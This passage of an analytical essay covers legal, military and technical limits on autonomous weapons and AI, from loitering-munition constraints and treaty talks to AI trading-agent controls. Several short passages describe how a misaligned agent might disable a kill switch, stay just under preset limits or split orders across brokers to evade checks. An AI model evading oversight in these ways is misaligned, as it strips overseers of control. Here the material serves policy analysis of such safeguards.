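A team of military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre provides British law of war advice. According to the centre's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), they assess every new weapon at milestones in its procurement and consider how the law may develop during its service life. The ministry's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, also requires weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement".

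This phrase is about as vague as the American one. The two procedures differ more in their legal force and in how much is public. Britain has ratified the Protocol, so its review is a treaty duty that no minister can waive, and a British court or an ally could say that a missing review broke the law. In the United States, the senior approvals are required by a policy that one official can set aside and the department can rewrite. But the American directive lists who must approve an autonomous weapon, when, and on what findings, so a senator can ask which of those findings officials never made. Britain has no comparable published list and keeps its reviews confidential.

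### Setting limits on a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small explosive drone that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives on it. Israel's Harpy has hunted radar transmitters this way since the early 1990s. Just Security reports that in 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that Ukrainian intelligence says can find and attack targets without an operator.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone spots a company of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches munitions that will arrive 20 minutes later. Jamming has cut the radio link, so the munitions must find the tanks without an operator's help. At launch the attack looks semi-autonomous, because an officer chose a particular formation. Just Security uses a similar case, in which the tanks have scattered by the time the munitions arrive, to show a gap in the definition. If the munitions now search for single tanks, they may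 be choosing targets that nobody selected.

The commander can reduce the danger by limiting what the munitions may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended such limits in 2021, and some states want them in a treaty, but each limit makes the munitions less useful militarily.

**Target type.** The safest targets are objects that are military by nature and easy to recognise. A munition that attacks only a certain kind of military radar will rarely hit a civilian, but the enemy can defeat it by switching the radar off. One that attacks only tanks cannot attack the ammunition lorries behind them, even if destroying the lorries would stop the advance sooner. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons from targeting people, because a fighter who is surrendering or wounded is no longer a lawful target and a sensor may not detect the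 difference. An army that accepted this ban could not use such weapons against infantry.

**Area.** A tank that drives at 20 kilometres an hour for t hours can be anywhere within 20t kilometres of where the drone saw it, so the area to search is

area = π × (20t)².

After 20 minutes, the tanks could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres, compared with only 35 after 10 minutes. Suppose there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the munition mistakes one in 1,000 for a tank. If it searches all 140 square kilometres without finding a real tank, it examines 280 vehicles, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁸⁰, or about 24%. Over 35 square kilometres, the chance is about 7%. But if the tanks had 20 minutes to spread out evenly, a munition confined to the smaller area would miss three-quarters of them. The brigade could avoid this by keeping its munitions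 within 10 minutes' flight of the enemy, but the munitions would be easier to destroy there.

The longer a munition stays in the air, the less reliable the commander's judgement about civilians becomes, because refugees may start using the road. Limiting flights to 15 minutes reduces this problem, but it also means that guarding a place takes more munitions. Covering a road junction for eight hours takes 32 munitions that fly for 15 minutes each, but only four that fly for two hours each.

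**Number of attacks.** Munitions with the same software make the same mistakes, so 20 of them might all attack a convoy of farm machinery. If the brigade may send only four before a person checks the results, it can destroy at most four vehicles by mistake. But the enemy is more likely to stop every munition in a small group. If it has a 70% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 76% for a group of four (1 − 0.7⁴) and 99.9% for a group of 20.

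With the link jammed, the munition cannot ask an operator for help, so it has to break off whenever it reaches a limit. A timer and a boundary in separate hardware are safer than instructions to the targeting software, because a fault or a misaligned goal in that software could affect how it follows instructions. The four limits cap the damage and give the commander something definite to approve, but none of them prevents a mistaken attack inside the permitted area.

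### Who answers for an unlawful attack

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned that it could choose badly. The commander did not choose the target and could not predict which one the weapon would choose. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Critics of autonomous weapons call this lack of anyone to hold responsible the accountability gap.

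A war crime generally requires intent, or at least recklessness. Commanders are also criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. So if a faulty classifier directs a munition at a bus, a prosecutor may have no one to charge.

Governments that want to keep autonomous weapons reply that people remain responsible, because someone approved the weapon and someone launched it. An officer who launches a weapon without being able to foresee roughly what it will hit has failed to take precautions, whatever the weapon then does. The state is also responsible under the Protocol, which makes a party to a conflict answerable for all acts by members of its armed forces. It may owe compensation even without proof of intent.

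The reply works well against recklessness but is weaker when everyone acted reasonably and the weapon still failed, though perhaps nobody deserves punishment in that case. Human error already leaves a similar gap. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban position and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. State responsibility does not depend on individual guilt, but victims can rarely enforce it because foreign states are usually immune from suits in national courts.

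Autonomy could widen the gap in accountability by spreading the decision over so many officials, programmers and officers that each can blame another. Two proposals in the U.S. Congress would identify people in advance. One bill defines a "designated commander" for each autonomous weapon, and the House draft of the defence bill would require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends its use. These measures would make an attack easier to investigate, provided that the records survive and the government wants an investigation.

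### The Minab school strike

Requiring a person to approve each target is meant to prevent unlawful attacks and disputes about blame. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put great pressure on this safeguard. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children.

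AI's role in the strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

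The speed of the campaign alone does not show that officers approved targets blindly. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once. Giving each target 20 minutes of one person's attention would take 333 hours of work a day, or 14 people on duty around the clock. An investigator would need to know how many people checked targets, how long they spent on this target, and whether they had any information that did not come from the same system.

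The last point could matter most, as with the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. If an old database listed the school as a military building, checking the database again would have confirmed the error, but a recent photograph might have exposed it. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies whether the mistake began with a clerk or a model. A 2023 revision of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also requires commanders to presume that an object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

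Directive 3000.09 offered little protection here. A system that recommends targets to people who then decide is not an autonomous weapon, and if officials do not count it as a weapon system, the directive does not apply. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that finds and assigns targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tests and approvals would then cover the stage where many targeting errors start. Officials would also have to decide which of the army's many databases and map programs belong to the chain.

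### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can try to impose limits that the law does not. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts how the arrangement with Anthropic broke down. The Pentagon asked the companies to permit use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

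On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued in two courts.

Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that today's models "are simply not reliable enough to power" them. Anthropic also maintained that the government was punishing it for its views. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses a tool it has paid for. Officials feared that a supplier able to object to one operation might restrict the model during another. No one had publicly shown that the Pentagon used Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, so the argument was about future uses.

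Two federal courts, applying different laws, reached different results on the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

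The contract terms therefore failed to constrain military use. They could delay the Pentagon and start a public debate, but three other suppliers already had contracts. One company's refusal constrains the Pentagon only if the others refuse too, and each of them gains by accepting. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon also adopted a policy in January requiring all suppliers to accept "any lawful use". NSPM-11 then ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

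There are good reasons for that order, since without it an unelected executive, or a spy who had stolen the company's access, could stop a lawful defence. But the supplier may be the first to discover that its model is misaligned. Under the order, it cannot switch the model off itself and must persuade the military to do so, perhaps during a battle that the model appears to be winning.

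## Securing limits between rival states

Weapons reviews and approval procedures restrain a state's own forces but not the enemy's. An army that limits its munitions to 15 minutes of flight will be tempted to drop the limit once it faces an opponent without one. Rival governments can try to remove that temptation by agreeing to the same limit, but no court or police force can make them keep it.

### Why a state may reject a limit it wants

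Two rival states may each refuse to sign a ban on weapons that find and attack people without an operator, even if both would prefer that neither use them. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the worst result for either state is to keep the ban while the other breaks it. A government that distrusts its rival will expect that result, so its refusal to sign is only weak evidence that it wants the weapons.

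To deter cheating, an agreement between rival states must define the forbidden conduct, provide a way to detect breaches, and be backed by a response that leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. The other state often responds only by building the same weapon, which leaves both where they would have been without the agreement.

Late detection makes any response less effective. Suppose a breach pays T for k rounds before the other side answers it, and P in every round after that. The breach is then worth

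[T(1−δᵏ) + δᵏP]/(1−δ),

while steady cooperation is worth R/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when R ≥ T(1−δᵏ) + δᵏP, which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the payoffs used earlier, the right-hand side is 0.5. The table gives the discount factor that each side then needs.

| Rounds before the answer (k) | Required discount factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
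| 10 | 0.93 |

A government that values next year 80% as much as this one will keep the agreement if its rival would respond to a breach within three years, because 0.8³ is 0.51, but not if the response would take four years, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41.

Inspectors don't have to be certain of finding a breach. If they have the same chance q of finding it every year, the agreement holds when q ≥ (T−R)(1−δ)/[δ(R−P)]. For the same government, the minimum q is 25%, so inspections with a 75% chance of missing a breach each year could still deter that government.

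The delay includes the time a state takes to respond as well as the time it takes to discover the cheating. A state that catches its rival in the first year but needs five more to build a matching weapon has gained little from its inspectors. It could shorten the delay by keeping a research programme ready, but the rival may see that programme as preparation to cheat. The formula also assumes that the victim can still respond, which is not the case if a hidden weapon wins the war in the first round.

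### Checking software

Limits on autonomous weapons can be harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count the missiles in them, but the forbidden part of an autonomous weapon may be a few lines of code in a drone that the agreement permits. If the requirement for an operator's approval is only a software setting, an army could show inspectors a compliant drone and send an update the next day that removes the requirement from thousands of drones.

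The breach might then stay hidden until the next battle, and even a battle might not reveal it, because a wrecked drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its last attack. Armies also have a good reason to keep inspectors away from their targeting software, since a rival who understood it could learn to fool it.

A secure chip in each drone could report a digital fingerprint of the software it runs, which inspectors could compare with that of the approved version without reading the code. After a dispute, investigators could open sealed records showing who approved each attack. But both methods depend on hardware that the owner cannot secretly alter, and neither would reveal a drone that the owner never declared. Limits on what inspectors can see, such as the number of drones, their range or their warheads, are easier to check, but they also restrict human-operated weapons, so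 armies have more reason to resist them.

Governments have not yet decided how to treat software changes even within their own forces. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American and French delegates both said states needed more time to agree on when a modified system requires a new review. The French delegate added that states had not agreed on limits to a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

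### The autonomous weapons negotiations

The preparatory meeting was part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons one type at a time through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The convention's newest protocol dates from 2003, as Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

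On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of government experts agreed on "elements" for a future document. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes them in detail. The elements define a lethal autonomous weapon much as the American directive defines an autonomous one, but exclude cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing. Under the elements, states should limit the weapon's targets, area, duration and scale as appropriate, keep it under responsible human command, and be able to stop it where feasible, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

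Every member could accept this text because it mostly restates duties they already had. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised it in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for reflecting the areas where governments had moved closer together. But the ICRC also found that the group had not agreed on what to prohibit, 日本時事新聞 reports. A ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but did not reach the final version. Austria's delegate complained in September that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

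The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what the experts should do next. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, had proposed that the experts draft a protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft within a year. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document.

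| Mandate | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted text | A document whose legal nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

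A campaigner told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany favoured negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they agreed on a mandate only in the early hours of 21 November.

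Under that mandate, the experts will write a document on how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. The mandate does not contain the word "negotiate". The experts' first session begins on 1 March 2027, and in 2028 they are to recommend whether states should adopt the document as a binding protocol.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The new mandate is some progress because it covers the document itself, while the previous one covered only the elements of a document. But the members did not decide whether the rules will be binding or whether they will forbid any particular weapon. The experts must also work by consensus, so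 the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

### The General Assembly vote

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution asking the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

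Fewer countries support a binding treaty than this vote suggests. The resolution calls for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be a set of voluntary guidelines. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and 98 that supported or were open to negotiating them at the review conference.

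The General Assembly cannot impose a treaty, but a majority could negotiate one outside the convention. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined. At the September meeting, Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa warned against moving talks on autonomous weapons to another forum. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without the major powers would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Such a treaty could still influence arms makers that sell to its members, but it would do little to protect a country whose likely enemies had stayed out.

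### The arguments for and against a treaty

Supporters of new rules argue that the existing ones are too general. In the example of the scattered tanks, one commander might let a munition search 35 square kilometres and another 140, and each could claim to have taken every feasible precaution. Austria's delegate warned that different national interpretations could undermine the law. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The ICRC wants similar bans, and limits on other autonomous weapons.

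The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty, answers the objection that governments are too hostile to negotiate by pointing out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention date from the Cold War.

The United States said in a paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also maintains, as it did in its earlier working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, for example if a munition could recognise a hospital and turn away, which a shell cannot do. Russia also sees humanitarian advantages, and thinks each state should decide for itself how to control its weapons.

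American officials also fear that a treaty would hamper only the countries that obey it, as Breaking Defense reported in 2023. India's delegate made the related point in September that states face different security realities.

Autonomous weapons might benefit civilians, which is a good argument against banning all of them. The ICRC's proposal is narrower and would still allow a munition that avoids hospitals. Because detailed rules about today's software would soon be out of date, a treaty could state lasting duties and leave technical standards to a document that its members can revise.

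The objection that rivals will cheat is harder to answer, because states again face the prisoner's dilemma and software makes cheating easy to hide. But it also applies to voluntary guidelines, which equally handicap a state that follows them when its rivals do not. The objection is weaker against a ban on unpredictable weapons than against a ban on targeting people, because commanders already have reason to avoid a weapon that might attack their own troops, whereas every army at war would be tempted by one that reliably finds enemy infantry.

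### Two earlier arms bans

In 1995, before any army had used blinding lasers in war, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It permits lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if they sometimes damage eyes. By May 2026 it had 111 parties, and no country had openly used a blinding laser in battle.

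The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

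Neither the ban on blinding lasers nor the ban on germ weapons provided for routine inspections, so inspections cannot explain why the first held and the second did not. Much of the difference is probably due to how much states thought they would gain by breaking each ban. Blinding enemy soldiers gives an army little advantage when it can already shoot them, and the protocol let armies keep the lasers they really wanted. Soviet leaders, however, evidently thought germ weapons were worth a huge investment.

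Late detection made that choice safer for them, since 17 years passed between the treaty's opening and Pasechnik's defection. With the earlier payoffs, deterring a breach that benefits the violator for 17 years requires a discount factor of 0.96. The formal response was also weak. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Inspections might also have helped by removing one motive for cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors can reassure an honest state that its rival is also honest.

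Autonomous weapons are more like germ weapons than lasers, both in how much states want them and in how easily states can hide them. Ukraine and Russia have strong reasons to want drones that keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, and a campaigner told Reuters that the media had already reported early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. A general ban would therefore be much harder to keep than the laser protocol. A narrower ban on less useful weapons would have a better chance of holding.

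### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have reached one understanding about AI in war. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement is not a treaty. It does not define human control or set a penalty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. It may still last, because neither government has much to gain from breaking it. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up power and risks an accidental war. If a breach raised a country's payoff only from 3 to 3.2, a discount factor of 0.79 would be enough to sustain cooperation even if the breach stayed hidden for ten rounds.

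A government could be more tempted to automate retaliation if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. It could transmit launch orders automatically after an attack had destroyed the high command, although, according to accounts of the system, a few officers in a bunker still had to activate the final step. A country with a similar fear and better software might decide to automate that step too.

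The statement also covers only the final decision. A president whose warnings and options all come through an AI system might have only formal control over that decision. The two governments could make the statement more useful by specifying what information the president must receive from sources independent of AI, and by agreeing to notify each other of false alarms. Such notice would address a dangerous failure in Payne's simulated crises, where no model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident.

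### Deterrence by sabotage

Some researchers think rival states can restrain each other without an agreement. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

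Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang begin their argument with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it first might dominate all others, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop any project that seems close to building it. They could start with spying, move to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and then openly attack power stations or the data centres themselves. If every government expects this, none should gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this position. They recommend making it more stable by communicating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

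MAIM would replace inspectors with spies and punishment with prevention. Prevention has a real advantage here, because a state that reached superintelligence first might not have to fear later rounds of the game. It would also work against misaligned systems, provided that the sabotage came before the system escaped. But it has to succeed very often. Suppose a finished project is worth G to its owner and a sabotaged one costs C. With a probability p of sabotage, going ahead is worth (1−p)G − pC, so rivals deter the project only if

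p ≥ G/(G+C).

If the gain from success is nine times the loss from failure, rivals must be able to stop the project at least 90% of the time, and this threshold rises to 99% if the gain is 99 times the loss.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can see one another's progress well enough. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what is running inside, and a better algorithm may need less hardware than anyone expects. Rivals might make a dangerous mistake by overlooking the project that matters or bombing one that was designing medicines. Spies could do better than satellites, since AI companies employ thousands of people who use ordinary phones and office software. But the more effective the spying, the harder governments will work to stop it by isolating their researchers and moving projects underground.

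*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND paper by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, challenged the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction deters a sudden, unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM has to deter research, which is gradual and has many peaceful uses, so it is much less clear when a state should carry out its threat. A state that expected its rival's data centres to be better protected next year would also have a reason to attack now, while nuclear deterrence is most stable when neither side gains by striking first.

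Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. AI developers can keep copies of their models in several places and restart a spoiled training run. Repeated attacks could cause a long delay, but each would give the victim another chance to retaliate. An open attack on a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war between nuclear powers.

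The threat of sabotage probably discourages the most blatant race for dominance, because no government could be sure its rivals would not respond. It is a poor substitute for inspections, since a state that cannot tell a dangerous project from a harmless one cannot assure its rival that restraint will keep it safe. Rivals who agreed on which projects to avoid, and let each other check, would have fewer reasons to attack, but they would still need a way to check software.

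## Setting limits on AI trading agents

Unlike rival states, traders on a stock exchange answer to a higher authority. Their orders pass through a broker or trading firm and then the exchange, and either can refuse them. Regulators in the United States and Europe require checks along this route, many of which they introduced or tightened after costly failures of simple trading programs. The checks apply whether a person or an AI agent produced the order.

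### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Suppose an investment fund lets an AI agent manage some of its money, and the agent sends the fund's broker an order to sell 100,000 shares at $50 each, worth $5 million in total. In the United States, the broker must follow the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The European Union's equivalent is Article 17 of MiFID II, a 2014 directive, along with the detailed standards in RTS 6.

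The broker's system first checks authorisation. American brokers may give market access only to people and accounts they have approved in advance. European firms must also tell their regulator that they trade by algorithm, and orders carry a code identifying the algorithm that produced them. This check shows whose account the agent is using, but not whether the agent still pursues the fund's aims.

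Both sets of rules require limits on order size and price but let firms choose the numbers. If the agent enters 10 million shares instead of 100,000, or $5 instead of $50, the system should reject the order. The European rules also cap the number of messages a firm can send and require a throttle that disables a strategy after it has repeated a set number of times, until a staff member turns it back on.

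An agent could get around a limit on order size by splitting a $5 million order into 1,000 orders of $5,000, so brokers also have to check the total. The Market Access Rule requires them to block any order that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, or the broker itself past a preset capital limit. Position limits cap how much of an asset or contract one trader may hold. Firms set their own, and American regulators also set them for 25 physical commodities, partly to stop anyone from cornering the supply. But a broker's credit check covers only the orders it receives, so an agent with accounts at five brokers could build up a much larger position than any one of them would allow.

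Capital requirements make a trading firm keep enough of its own money to absorb losses. A European firm that trades on its own account needs at least €750,000, and the requirement rises as the firm grows. One part of the calculation is 0.1% of the average value of the shares it trades each day, so an average daily turnover of €1 billion adds €1 million to the requirement. A faulty agent can lose far more than that in minutes, so capital is a poor substitute for checks that stop faulty orders.

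### Monitoring and kill switches

Staff need to watch an agent while it trades. In Europe, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem. American brokers must ensure that their surveillance staff immediately receive reports of completed trades. An agent that sends 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before a European alert appeared. Firms therefore need automatic limits to deal with fast failures and can leave slower ones to staff.

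A *kill switch* cancels all of an agent's outstanding orders at once. RTS 6 requires European firms to have one that works on every exchange they use. The Market Access Rule does not mention kill switches, but FINRA, American brokers' self-regulatory body, recommends them. Many exchanges also offer their own.

A kill switch does not undo completed trades. If the agent has already sold $500 million of borrowed shares, the firm still has to buy them back, perhaps at a higher price. The firm should also prevent the agent from accessing the switch, because a misaligned agent might try to disable it.

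### Price bands and circuit breakers

An order can pass every check at the broker and still move prices sharply, especially if many similar orders arrive with it. American exchanges therefore set their own limits, keeping the price of each share within a band under a plan called Limit Up–Limit Down. The band for a large company's share usually extends 5% either side of its average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50.

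The band moves with the average, so it does not stop a steady slide. A market-wide *circuit breaker* does, because it compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with its previous day's close. These are the main American thresholds.

| Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|
| A large company's share reaches the edge of its 5% band | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes if the price stays there for 15 seconds |
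| A smaller company's share reaches the edge of its 10% band | The same |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 13% | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% | The market closes for the day |

The bands are wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for large companies' shares in the last 25 minutes of the day. Falls of 7% or 13% do not stop trading after 3:25 p.m. The 7% rule halted the market on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

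MiFID II requires every European exchange to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large price move. Each exchange sets its own thresholds, and the EU has no equivalent of the American rule that halts trading on all exchanges at once when the market falls 7%.

### The 2010 Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

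Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and then sold them on to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. The futures fell about 5% in less than five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise.

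Trading in the shares themselves had no such pause. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy had safety checks that stopped their programs from trading after a sudden fall, so buyers withdrew as prices dropped. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their level minutes earlier, some at a cent a share. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

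The most obvious missing check was a limit on price or speed in the selling program. The exchanges also had no common price bands for single shares. At the time, the market-wide circuit breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not have stopped trading. Within weeks, regulators introduced trading pauses for single shares. In 2013 they began replacing these pauses with the present price bands and lowered the market-wide threshold to 7%.

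The joint report did not settle the cause. The futures exchange disputed its emphasis on one seller, and American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had used software to place large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. But the price bands work even when the cause is unknown, so they can also limit the damage from an AI agent whose behaviour nobody understands.

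### Knight Capital's lost 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order against the company, a technician had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched that program on.

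When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, and the old program began sending orders. It was designed to break a large order into small ones until it had filled the total, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, so it did not stop once an order was filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

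Staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, so the old program started running there too. A kill switch would have let them stop the trading before looking for the cause.

An automatic limit would have worked better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted trades, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. At the average rate the positions grew, the account would have reached that limit in about a second. The Market Access Rule already required such controls, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. A group of investors had rescued the company with $400 million within days of the unwanted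 trades, and it merged with a rival in 2013.

In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which set stricter rules for testing and maintaining systems, but it covers exchanges and other central systems, not brokers like Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Europe's throttle on repeated strategies addresses Knight's failure more directly.

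Knight's program was far simpler than an AI agent and did nothing to avoid being stopped. A strategically capable agent could learn the limits and stay just below each one, or spread its orders among several brokers. Regulators can compare the brokers' records later, but that does not block the orders. The checks are therefore much stronger against an agent's errors than against deliberate evasion.

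### How herding amplifies a fall

Limits on each agent do little to control what traders call herding, when many agents act alike. If 1,000 agents each sell $5 million of shares in response to the same news, each order may be within that agent's limits, but together they sell $5 billion, more than the program that set off the Flash Crash sold.

Suppose a piece of bad news lowers the market by 2%, and each fall triggers sales that cause a further fall r times its size. After n rounds, the total fall is

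2% × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = 2% × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

If r is less than 1, this approaches 2%/(1 − r). The table shows the total after each round for two values of r.

| Round | Total fall if r = 0.8 | Total fall if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
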